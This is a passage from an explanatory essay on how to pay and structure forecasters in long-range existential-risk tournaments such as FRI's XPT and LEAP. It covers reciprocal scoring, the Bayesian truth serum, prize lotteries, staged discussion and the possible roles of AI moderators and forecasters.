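The second study, in August 2020, used two teams of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records. They forecast US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, first as things stood and then supposing that the whole country immediately adopted one of 11 policies or one of two bundles of policies. The difference between the forecasts was the estimated effect of each policy or bundle.

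Ordinary conditional forecasts can mislead. Governments are more likely to require masks when a pandemic is bad, so a forecaster might rightly expect more deaths if there is a mask mandate, even if they believe masks save lives. Asking about a mandate that starts at once, with everything else unchanged, avoids this confusion. Nobody will ever observe the outcome of that hypothetical, so the organizers instead paid each person according to the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. People worked alone for the first four days, and then could talk to their own team but never to the other one.

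The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021 (1 would be an identical ranking). They estimated that combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save over 40,000 lives in 2020, the most of any option. Some later studies supported parts of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning only large gatherings. Others found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. However, the forecasters were judging a stricter order than most of the US had.

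Two groups can agree and still share a large error, as these teams did. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but there had been almost 317,000 by the end of September. These are the only forecasts in the study that anyone could check directly, because they concerned the country as it was. The teams could still have been right about which policies work best.

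Alexander liked the study but suggested another reason not to be too impressed by sensible rankings. A forecaster could find the best published paper on COVID policies and repeat its results. If both teams did this, they would also agree with each other. Finding the best paper is a useful skill, but the teams would be much less independent than they look.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, the researchers asked the forecasters whether they had reported what they believed. Of the 19 who answered, 12 said they always had and seven said they sometimes had not. Those seven put the average difference between their beliefs and their reports at only 15%. Still, over a third of a carefully chosen group had sometimes misreported their beliefs, even though the subject gave them no obvious reason to expect the other team to be far off.

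### Objections to reciprocal scoring

When forecasters are rewarded for giving the same answer, any shared number can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own answer. In Karger and colleagues' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious research. In each case, anyone who switched alone would lose the prize.

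Karger and colleagues reply that a few conscientious people can rule out the lazy answers. If Anna always does the research, and the others know that someone will, then Bob and Charlie can win only by doing it too. This reply assumes that everyone who does the research reaches the same answer, which is just what did not happen in the XPT. It also depends on the all-or-nothing prize. The scheme they actually recommend uses the other team's median, and one diligent person in a team of twelve hardly moves a median. (Even in the example, if Bob and Charlie are both lazy, neither can win by switching alone.)

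Their more formal model relies on people caring about the truth. A forecaster loses something for being far from the truth, with weight α, and something for being far from the average forecast, with weight π, which represents the prize. The best forecast is then a weighted average:

Best forecast = (α × best estimate of the truth + π × expected average forecast) / (α + π)

If each forecaster has only their own unbiased evidence, that evidence is also their best guide to what others will say, so they do best to report it. A larger prize then leads them to do more research. But if people care only about money (α = 0), honest reporting is no longer the only stable outcome. For example, if everyone adds two percentage points to their honest estimate, nobody gains by stopping. Reciprocal scoring can therefore make conscientious forecasters work harder, but it still depends on their being conscientious.

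**The scheme rewards shared bias.** Someone who expects the others to be too optimistic should report an optimistic number. Karger and colleagues answer that this stops being a good strategy when the reference group has an excellent record, because there is then little reason to expect bias. Their answer depends heavily on who is in the group. In the interview, Karger gave the example of a random person in New York, who might be expected to say 50% to any complicated question. Superforecasters are a good reference group for forecasts of the coming year. Their record is much weaker evidence of their accuracy on extinction by 2100, and someone who thinks they underestimate AI will still expect them to be biased.

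**The scheme punishes people for knowing more than others.** Suppose a forecaster finds an important article in a language that few people read. If the other team hasn't seen it, using it will cost the forecaster money. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If each has only a 1% chance, that rises to about 61%. Much of what a specialist knows is also a sense of which arguments are sound, and others may read those arguments and reject them.

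Paying people to match each other also gives too much weight to information that everyone has. Suppose a published estimate of some risk is 5%, a forecaster's own research points to 1%, and the two are equally reliable. The forecaster's best estimate is 3%. But everyone on the other team has also seen the 5%, while their private research will vary. In the model above, a forecaster who cares equally about the truth and about matching would report about 3.7%, and one who cares only about matching would report 5%. Waggoner and Chen proved more generally in 2014 that a game which pays two people for similar answers draws out what is common knowledge between them. An organizer who uses such payments should be especially careful about background material like the XPT's list of earlier AI estimates.

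**People can be lazy or cheat.** Friends on opposite teams could agree on an answer in advance. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous, using more than two teams, and requiring people to contribute visibly to their team's discussion. Alexander doubted that this would stop a determined cheater but noted that most tournaments are open to cheating and still work.

### What the XPT paid for

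In their 2022 proposal, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock treated predictions of other people's forecasts as a "silver standard", to trust only so far as they reduced noise or bias or helped predict real events. They recommended "shadowing", in which every question that will take years to resolve has a partner asking what other forecasters will say about it. The XPT followed this plan. Beyond taking part, participants could earn money for three things:

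1. Accuracy on short-run questions. FRI set aside part of its grant to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule.
2. Predicting other people's forecasts. On the questions about existential risk, participants predicted what the superforecasters would say and what the experts in the field would say.
3. Persuasive rationales, the written explanations of their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to test whether these, like good predictions of other people, are an early sign of a reliable long-range forecaster.

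FRI did not pay participants for the accuracy of their own forecasts about existential risk. Participants therefore had no financial incentive for accuracy when they gave the well-known figures, such as the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI.

Asking for the two numbers separately let an expert who believed 3% and expected the superforecasters to say 0.5% report both. Experts had no financial reason to hide their own opinion, and FRI could see both what they believed and how well they understood the other side. The people they were predicting were not trying to match anyone, which removes the problem of arbitrary shared answers.

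The drawback is that participants had no financial incentive to take care over the forecast that readers most want. In the 2021 experiment, people with no incentive for accuracy gave worse forecasts. However, they were online survey-takers who spent about half an hour on ten questions, while XPT participants had volunteered for months of work. Karger also pointed out that previous surveys of experts on existential risk had not paid for accuracy, so the XPT's unpaid answers are easier to compare with them.

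It is less clear what the paid predictions measure. A person may predict superforecasters well because they reason well, because they know many superforecasters, or because they hold typical opinions themselves. The XPT participants who were best at predicting others gave lower estimates of risk, but this alone doesn't show whether they were right.

The bonus for persuasion also conflicted with the bonus for prediction, which people could earn by knowing what other participants thought, without changing their minds. Offering both seems sensible in a persuasion tournament, because if FRI had paid only for predictions, someone with an unusual argument would have had no financial reason to share it.

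### Why prizes for the best forecasters cause trouble

Organizers with small budgets often give one or a few large prizes to the forecasters with the best scores. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, show that this can remove the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. Under such a rule, forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe, but a contestant who wants to come first may have a better chance of winning by reporting something else.

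Suppose ten people compete for one prize on a single question, and all believe the event has a 60% chance of happening. If they all report 60%, they tie and each has a one in ten chance of winning. But if one of them reports 61%, that person wins whenever the event happens, which they expect 60% of the time. Reporting 59% instead would give them a 40% chance of winning, so misreporting in either direction is far better for them than reporting what they believe.

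The effect is worse for rare events. If everyone believes that a disaster has a 3% chance, a person who reports 0% while the others report 3% will win 97% of the time. A tournament on unlikely disasters with a single prize would therefore give people a reason to understate the risks. Adding more questions reduces the role of luck but does not remove this incentive, because someone who gives overly extreme forecasts on all of them has a greater chance of an exceptionally good score and of a terrible one.

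Paying everyone according to their score solves this, but it spreads the money thinly. Witkowski and colleagues propose keeping the single prize but awarding it by lottery, with each person's chance of winning rising in proportion to how much their proper score beats the others' average. People then maximize their chance of winning by maximizing their expected score, so honesty is best again. Under a simple version of this lottery, if one of the ten people in the example reported 70%, their chance of winning would fall from 10% to 9.9%. However, a worse forecaster will often win by luck. When there are many questions, the organizer can run a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster then becomes increasingly likely to win as the number of questions grows, provided that learning about one event would not change people's forecasts of another.

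In the 2021 test of reciprocal scoring, only the top five in each group of over 400 won anything, so both groups had a reason to make bold guesses. This doesn't obviously favour either group, but it means the study compared imperfect versions of the two incentives. The COVID study avoided the problem by paying everybody by distance.

Competing for rank also discourages people from sharing what they know, because giving a rival a useful fact hurts their own rank as much as making a mistake. This hardly matters when people forecast alone, but it could seriously damage a persuasion tournament, where people are meant to explain their reasons.

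### The Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for agreeing with a group, so it gives dissenters a reason to hide their views. The Bayesian truth serum, which the behavioural economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is meant to get honest answers from dissenters as well. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gives it.

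An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately. The method relies on people usually treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think, and so expecting it to be more popular than their opponents do.

For example, an organizer might ask a panel whether the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is at least 1%. Suppose that panelists who think it is expect 40% of the panel to answer yes, while those who think the risk is lower expect 20% to do so. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each side is sure of its figure and knows what the other side predicts.

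| | Expected score for "at least 1%" | Expected score for "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| Person who believes it is at least 1% | 0.42 | −0.17 |
| Person who believes it is below 1% | −0.14 | 0.06 |

Both people expect to do better by telling the truth, even though the first knows they are in a minority. According to Karger, Monrad and colleagues, a 2017 experiment by Frank and others found that Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys.

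The method works best with a large group and a short list of possible answers. It assumes that people start from the same background beliefs and differ only because they have seen different evidence. It is also hard to explain, so most participants have to trust the organizer that honest answers score best.

An organizer who wants to use the method in a persuasion tournament should do so before the discussion starts. After months of debate, everyone may know that 40% of the panel says "at least 1%". They will then all predict 40%, and both answers will score zero, because the ratio of actual to predicted share is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Forecasters would then get no reward for answering honestly.

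Even when it works, the Bayesian truth serum shows only what people believe, and an honest panel can still be wrong. The method also gives people less reason to do research than a payment tied to a real event does.

### Short-term proxies and chains of markets

Another approach is to pay for accuracy on questions that will resolve soon and seem connected to the distant one. A major advantage is that these forecasts can be scored against what actually happens. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend a cluster of such questions, each strongly related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to the others, so that they don't all measure the same thing. For example, an organizer who wants to know whether AI will severely disrupt white-collar work by 2040 could ask forecasters about several early signs chosen by experts, then see how many appear.

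But someone has to judge how the early signs relate to the outcome, and paying for accurate forecasts of the signs doesn't test that judgment. A forecaster could predict every early sign correctly and still be wrong about what the signs mean for 2100. And when both sides expect the same early signs, as Morris says they often did in the XPT, the results can't show which side is right.

A more elaborate idea is a chain of prediction markets. Alexander observes that nobody wants to tie up money until 2100, because even doubling it over 80 years is a return of less than 1% a year. An organizer could instead open a market that pays out in five years, based on the price of a second market that opens then. Each market would pay out on the price of the next, until one opened in 2095 pays out on the real event. No trader would have to wait more than five years. If traders expect later traders to be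 at least as well informed, they should bet on what they think is true.

Alexander thought a chain might also make small differences worth betting on. Someone who knows that a market priced at 50% should be at 52% would make only 4% in five years by waiting for the price to rise. If traders instead bet on which range the next price will fall into, such as 50% to 55%, that person could double their money.

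This might work for a question such as whether the US economy will be larger than China's in 2100, but it can't work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on a winning bet. The price of a bet on extinction by 2100 should therefore be close to zero in the 2095 market. Traders in 2090 would foresee this and pay close to zero as well, and so on back to today. A chain of markets also depends on every later market existing and attracting enough traders.

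### Asking a later panel

Some questions will become answerable soon but have no objective measure. By 2030, people will have a much better idea of how fast AI progressed in the previous five years, but they may still disagree about whether to call it slow or rapid. An organizer can ask forecasters to predict how a panel will vote on that question in 2030.

FRI did this in LEAP, its repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from a panel of 339 experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. Participants predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would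 choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for reality. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario.

FRI first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) and in comments on FRI's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Bouchard argued that participants had to choose the best match out of three scenarios, so choosing one did not mean that it would come true. Bouchard also argued that the number was a predicted share of votes, not a probability, and compared it to an election forecast, where a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

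The writer titotal then showed that FRI had mixed up three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" most often, and what share of the panel will choose it. In a simplified version of titotal's example, someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to do so if it doesn't. The expected share of votes is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. FRI scores the question by squared error, so this person's best answer is 36%, even though they think rapid progress has only a 23% chance. If FRI scored it by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%.

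The same calculation works backwards, from a person's answer to their belief. If someone with these expectations about the panel answers 23%, they believe rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. If they instead expect 5% of the panel to vote "rapid" when progress isn't rapid, the same answer means they believe the chance is about 21%. So nobody can infer the experts' beliefs from their answers without knowing how accurate they expect the panel to be.

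FRI accepted the criticism and corrected both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but it doesn't correct the answers of anyone who misread the question. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted doing so. If some respondents gave a probability and others a share of votes, the 23% averages answers to different questions.

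Karger defended asking about the panel. FRI can score such a prediction, and it separates the opinion of someone who will say "rapid" whatever happens from what that person expects other experts to say. Karger also pointed out that the error did not affect the report's main findings, which several kinds of evidence supported. These are good reasons to ask about the panel, but, as titotal suggested, FRI could also have separately asked the simpler question of how probable people themselves thought each scenario was. The XPT had used a similar arrangement three years earlier.

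### Which scheme to use

An organizer can match the payment to the kind of question:

| Question | What to pay for | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| An event within a few years | Accuracy, under a proper scoring rule | Pay everyone by score, or use a lottery |
| The effect of a policy that may never happen | Predictions of another skilled team's median | Keep the teams apart, and ask anonymously who shaded their answers |
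| A judgment people can make in a few years | Predictions of a later panel's vote | Ask for each person's own probability separately |
| What a divided group honestly believes | Answers under the Bayesian truth serum | Use it before the discussion |
| A measurable trend several decades away | Accuracy on early signs, or a chain of markets | Check that the signs really bear on the outcome |

For extinction by 2100, none of these payments can make people's own forecasts more accurate without also giving them a reason to answer a different question. The best arrangement is probably close to the XPT's, with an unpaid forecast of the risk, paid predictions of what each group will say, and paid short-run questions. When the predicted answers are probabilities below 1%, the organizer should score the predictions on a logarithmic scale, which is safe here because people have already recorded their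 own opinion separately.

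## Running the discussion in stages

Prizes for persuasive explanations only help if participants read one another's arguments and reply to them. FRI divided the XPT into four stages so that it could control who argued with whom and see when forecasts changed. One participant received the instructions for the first stage on 15 June 2022, and forecasts closed on 31 October, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By one superforecaster's account, the stages of persuasion took up nearly three months of that time. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports in its description of the stages:

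1. Participants forecast alone, with only the question and its background material in front of them. These forecasts allow a comparison of experts and superforecasters before either group has influenced the other.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They read their teammates' forecasts and reasons, discussed them in writing and could then revise their own. Comparing these forecasts with the first ones shows how far people move after talking to others of their own kind.
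3. FRI merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. The merged teams debated the questions again, and each member submitted new forecasts. Any further change came after people had met the other side.
4. Teams saw the forecasts and discussions of other teams, and members could revise one last time. This tests whether arguments persuade readers who took no part in making them. It also shows whether similar teams had reached similar conclusions.

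At every stage, participants submitted their own forecasts and did not have to agree on a team number. This kept lone dissenters visible in the data and let FRI track each person's forecasts from one stage to the next.

### Forecasting alone first

The main reason to start with solitary forecasts is that an average works best when people make different mistakes. Suppose each forecaster's error has the same variance, and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ. The average of n forecasts then has this share of one person's error variance:

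Remaining share = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

The average of 12 independent forecasts has about 8% of one person's error variance. If the forecasters have all read the same confident opening post and their errors correlate at 0.5, the share is 54%, so the twelve are worth fewer than two independent forecasters. An organizer who collects forecasts only after the discussion can't recover the ones people would have made independently.

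However, the first stage takes a lot of effort. One participant found a note showing that a single initial forecast about pandemics had taken around 90 minutes. At that rate, all 59 questions would take about 89 hours, but FRI had asked for a minimum of only 36 to 48 hours for the whole tournament.

FRI reduced the workload by asking people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions, but even those would take over 22 hours at 90 minutes each. Several participants agreed with the superforecaster who wanted fewer questions. Another, who doubted existential risk in general, found it tedious to reword the same doubt for each question. An organizer could reduce this repetition by asking for one general explanation and a short note on any question that needs something different.

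### Separate teams before mixed ones

Starting in separate teams gives experts time to work out their best case with people who know the vocabulary before they have to defend it to outsiders. It also lets the organizer distinguish the effect of ordinary discussion from the effect of meeting the other side.

But by the time the groups met in the XPT, people were tired. One participant recalled that they had already been working for months, and that FRI no longer required them to post in the forum, as it had in the first team stage. The participant also wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn. If so, separating the groups first made the later debate worse.

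An experiment on members of the public gives a reason to be careful when comparing these stages. Chen (2023), in *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments on Human Welfare*, analysed the forecasts of 518 people on subjects including climate, the economy and war. After forecasting alone, each person saw forecasts and reasons that Chen had adapted from experts' answers but presented as coming from five teammates. A random half of the participants saw five similar views, and the rest saw five different ones. People could then revise their forecasts.

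Participants who saw similar views revised their forecasts more often, but neither group's one-year forecasts became significantly more accurate. Five people may just seem more authoritative when they agree. If XPT participants reacted the same way, they would have changed their forecasts more in teams of people like themselves, even if the arguments there were no better. This evidence is indirect, since Chen's participants took a survey of at most 90 minutes and their invented teammates could not reply.

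An organizer could test whether the order matters by randomly assigning half of the teams straight to mixed groups. That would also bring some experts and superforecasters together while they still had the energy to argue.

### Team size, anonymity and live discussion

One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, said they had felt no connection with their team of about a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames" and thought teams of three to five would have been more engaging. That is plausible, but small teams may work poorly when their members are very different. Chen cites a 2021 study in which Pescetelli and colleagues found that diversity improved accuracy in groups of about 25 and reduced it in groups of about five. A compromise is to keep large teams but have two or three people from each side discuss one question at a time and report back.

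Anonymity helps people concede a point without embarrassment, and it stops a famous researcher from winning arguments on reputation. But it also makes claims that rest on experience hard to judge. If someone writes that a certain kind of attack is technically easy, it matters whether they have worked in a laboratory. Organizers can give people a permanent pseudonym with a short verified description, such as "virologist, ten years in research", though in a small field this may identify them.

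XPT participants discussed in writing and replied when they had time. This suits people in different time zones, lets them check sources before answering and leaves a record for researchers. It is also slow. The participant in the team of a dozen usually waited more than a week for feedback, and by then had to rely on notes because they had forgotten the details.

Laird, another participant, had often learned and changed their mind in conversation but could not remember ever doing so in a comment thread where people reply hours or days later. Laird wanted to use calls to examine assumptions, but acknowledged that they would be difficult to arrange and would make the communication much harder to analyse. Recording and transcribing the calls would now solve most of the second problem. Short calls between two people who disagree, followed by a written summary that both approve, would keep most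 of the advantages of writing but make anonymity harder to preserve.

Some arguments can't be shared with the whole group in any format because they contain dangerous information. One biology expert, who rated biological catastrophe as more likely than the superforecasters did, said the rules against sharing such information were part of the reason they failed to persuade the superforecasters. A sceptic who hasn't heard an argument may reasonably remain unconvinced. An organizer could let a few vetted superforecasters hear it in private and report only whether it changed their forecasts.

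### Moderators and team write-ups

A moderator can ask silent members for their reasons, send a question to the person best able to answer it, and stop two people from repeating themselves. But moderators have opinions too, and may press one side harder than the other, so they should probably follow a script. For example, they could ask each side to restate the other's argument until the other side accepts the summary.

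Write-ups matter because nobody can read everything. XPT participants exchanged millions of words, and reading just one million takes 67 hours at 250 words a minute. A good summary makes the fourth stage possible, but one written by a single tired volunteer may leave out the argument that would have persuaded someone, or make a divided team look united. It is safer to have each side write its own half and to print the full range of forecasts next to it. One participant saw little happen after the teams' write-ups came out, but admitted that this might reflect their own laziness.

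The format can be much shorter. For *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts with people's, 39 superforecasters each answered 20 questions over nine days. They worked alone for roughly the first half, then could see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question. Nine days may be too short for an argument about extinction, but one XPT superforecaster thought the discussion in that tournament had sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks.

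### How participants remember it

About a dozen of the 169 participants described the tournament in online comments after FRI published its results. Many remembered little discussion. One said that only about a third of their team joined in. Another said that perhaps 20% did after the first round, and that many questions got answers from only two or three people. Another participant carefully completed the whole first stage, found that nobody on the team (themselves included) had started a discussion, and asked to withdraw. Some also remembered incoherent answers.

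Other participants remembered the discussions more favorably. One thought most of the best discussions came in the later stages. Another changed a few forecasts because of debate within the team and saw teammates do the same. A third described several teammates' explanations as detailed and well supported, but recalled little effective persuasion after the team merged with the other group.

In one exchange that both participants described, a superforecaster who was worried about AI talked to a sceptic who found it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. The superforecaster recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the sceptic began to think the problem might be solvable. But the superforecaster suspected that the sceptic had similar doubts that they never got around to discussing.

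The sceptic later listed a dozen things that would have to happen before AI could wipe out humanity, including advances in robotics, governments giving up power and people failing to notice the danger in time. They suggested that the gap between a risk of about 30% and one of 1% could come from giving each step a 90% or a 70% chance. The arithmetic works: 0.9¹² is about 28% and 0.7¹² is about 1.4%. Now suppose somebody completely convinces the sceptic that one of the steps will happen. The forecast rises from 1.4% to only 2%, so a very successful argument would be almost invisible in the results. (People who worry about AI would deny that all twelve steps are necessary.)

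These accounts are good evidence that some teams barely functioned, but they can't establish how many, because the people who comment on a tournament may be those with the strongest feelings about it, and most were recalling events from the previous year. Accounts that contradict each other may also both be accurate, since one participant who looked at other teams' answers in the later rounds found that participation varied a great deal.

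The accounts also don't show that better discussion would have brought the groups together. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), few minds changed even among the most active participants. This weakens the explanation that people disagreed because they weren't paying attention, but doesn't rule it out, since an active person in a silent team has nobody to argue with. The person who blamed fatigue later said other causes were stronger. FRI's next study focused on AI and did more to help people explore their disagreements, but the two sides still ended far apart.

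Researchers could answer some of these questions more reliably from FRI's own records than from people's memories. They could count how many people posted in each team, measure how long posters waited for replies, and check whether forecasts moved more in the more active teams. Even if forecasts did move more there, the people in those teams might have been more willing to change their minds from the start.

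*Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) review FRI's report for the Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research. The Unjournal later asked the AI model Claude 4.5 to compare the reviewers' suggestions with the published journal version. In Claude's assessment, some changes might reflect the reviews, but FRI had not adopted several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal cautioned that the reviewers or Claude could be wrong. The request for more statistics seems reasonable for a study of teams. Teammates influence one another, so a simple count of participants overstates the evidence.

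### The missing comparison group

Every XPT participant took part in the discussion between the June and October forecasts, so there was no comparison group that forecast both times without it. FRI therefore can't tell how much of any change came from argument, since forecasts could have moved for several other reasons.

In September 2022 Vladimir Putin hinted that Russia might use nuclear weapons. A forecaster who raised their estimate of nuclear risk that month may have been responding to the news rather than to a teammate.

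**Second thoughts.** People who spend more time on a question may correct a hasty first answer even if they never read anyone else's.

The biology expert said that on AI questions they "just went with what everyone else was predicting", because they had little to contribute. In the data, this deference looks the same as persuasion.

Dropouts can change a group's median forecast even if nobody changes their mind. If seven experts say 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%, their median is 3%, but it rises to 5% if the two with the lowest forecasts leave. FRI can avoid this by comparing only people who forecast both times, but those who stay may differ from those who leave.

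These causes can also hide an effect. If the news made everyone more worried while the discussion made them less so, the forecasts might not change. So the lack of much movement in the XPT doesn't prove that the arguments had no effect.

The usual remedy is to give a random part of the participants the same questions on the same dates, but no discussion. Then:

Effect of discussion = change with discussion − change without it

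If forecasts fall from 3% to 2% among people who discuss a risk, and from 3% to 2.5% among people who don't, the discussion accounts for half a percentage point.

Such a study needs more people than it would if they answered independently, because teammates influence one another. n people in teams of m provide roughly as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent people, where ρ is the correlation between teammates' changes. If half of the XPT's participants, about 84, had discussed the questions in teams of 12 and ρ were 0.2, they would have provided about as much information as 26 independent people, which would make a modest effect hard to detect.

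One less demanding design is to delay the merger by a month for a random half of the teams and compare the two halves during that month, so everyone still meets the other side. Another is to have each team forecast all the questions but discuss only a random selection. This gives many comparisons within each team, although discussing one question about AI will probably affect people's answers to the others.

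Chen's experiment also lacked a group that saw no teammates' views. This omission mattered less than it did in the other study, because each person forecast and revised within a single survey, which left hardly any time for news to affect the revisions. But the experiment still can't separate the effect of teammates' arguments from the effect of being asked to reconsider.

### AI as a moderator or participant

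AI could now do some of the work that went badly in the XPT. It could answer factual questions in seconds and summarize a thread for someone who has missed a week. The participant who spent 90 minutes on one forecast thought GPT-4, which came out after the tournament, would have sped up reading on unfamiliar fields. Mellers, the arbiter in the Linda experiments, has also worked with colleagues on an AI-assisted adversarial collaboration.

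An AI moderator that talks to every team may misstate an argument to all of them in the same way, whereas a human moderator who misunderstands it misleads only one team. Participants should be able to correct the AI's summary of their views before the other side reads it. An organizer could also give the AI moderator to a randomly chosen subset of teams to see whether it helps.

Whether AI systems should forecast alongside people depends partly on how well they forecast. In July 2026 FRI reported that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, objected. The benchmark's original human baseline was fairly modest. *ForecastBench* used the superforecasters' median on each question, which came from an average of eight responses and sometimes only three. A larger group with more time might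 do better.

In FutureEval, a different series of contests run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, teams of professional forecasters beat teams of the best bots in every comparison up to the time of *AI forecasting in 2026*. The bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 in four successive quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, on a scale where zero means equal performance, though the −8.9 was not statistically significant. In a spring 2026 contest, a bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet placed 33rd against 1,130 people, but it also placed 33rd when compared with only the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

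These results don't necessarily contradict FRI's. The questions differ, the bots in the four team comparisons are over a year old, and newer models are much stronger. But all of these contests use questions that resolve soon. If an AI system matches superforecasters on them, its forecasts of extinction by 2100 are still open to the same doubt as theirs. The system may also have had access to the XPT's published results, in which case its agreement with either group would be poor independent evidence. And on questions about AI risk, its answers may reflect how its developer trained it.

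AI participants would make the missing comparison easy to run. An organizer could start a thousand copies of a model, have half of them debate, and have the other half forecast again without debating. This would show which arguments change the model's forecasts, which could help organizers decide which ones to test on people. The comparison would not show how experts and superforecasters respond to each other, because copies of one model share most of their knowledge and mistakes.

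## Measuring whether the discussion changed anyone's forecast

When the XPT closed, the experts still gave much higher probabilities than the superforecasters for most of the disasters the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had asked about. The table shows each group's final median. The AI figures come from Hadshar, the all-cause figures from FRI's announcement of the results, and the nuclear experts' median from a reader's comment on that announcement.

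| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | Which experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | AI |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | AI |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | AI |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | AI |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | AI |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | AI |
| Extinction from nuclear war by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% | Nuclear |
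| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% | All fields |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% | All fields |

The AI rows reflect only about 30 AI specialists, while the last two rows cover experts from every field, so subtracting the 3% from the 6% doesn't give the experts' forecast for the other dangers. The 6% is also easy to misread because the AI experts' first forecast for extinction from AI was also 6%. Even Karger, speaking from memory to Rodriguez and Harris, once gave 6% and 1% as the two groups' figures for AI.

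### How the AI gap compares with the others

FRI reported that, in percentage points, experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. For extinction by 2100, the gap was 2.6 points on AI and 0.5 points on nuclear war. But the ratios were almost the same, with the AI experts' median 7.9 times the superforecasters' and the nuclear experts' median 7.4 times. The disagreement about AI looks unusually large mainly because both groups thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction.

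On pathogens, the superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance of catastrophe and a 0.012% chance of extinction. If FRI's ranking applies to extinction, the experts' median for pathogens must have been at least 0.49%, about 40 times the superforecasters'. That would be the largest ratio of the three. FRI asked about pathogens only once, after the tournament, so there is no way to tell whether discussion would have narrowed this gap.

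The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their extinction forecasts by their catastrophe forecasts suggests they gave an AI catastrophe about an 18% chance of ending in extinction, compared with 2% for a nuclear one. The same calculation for the AI experts gives an AI catastrophe a 25% chance of ending in extinction. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide, but these suggest that the two groups disagreed much more about whether an AI catastrophe would happen than about whether it would cause extinction.

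The two groups were also fairly close on how fast AI would improve. The AI experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046, and the superforecasters expected one by 2060. FRI defined such a system by a long list of abilities. The AI experts expected three AI-written bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected them by 2050. But the superforecasters were more doubtful that AI would transform the economy abruptly. They gave only a 2% to 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the AI experts gave a 25% chance.

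### Comparing medians between stages

The simplest way to measure whether forecasts changed is to compare each group's median at different stages. When everyone forecast alone, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

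If the groups had persuaded each other, the superforecasters' median should have risen. It fell, and the gap narrowed only because the experts' median fell further. An organizer can show this by calculating how far each group moved towards the other's starting point:

Share of the gap closed = (group's last median − its first median) / (other group's first median − its first median)

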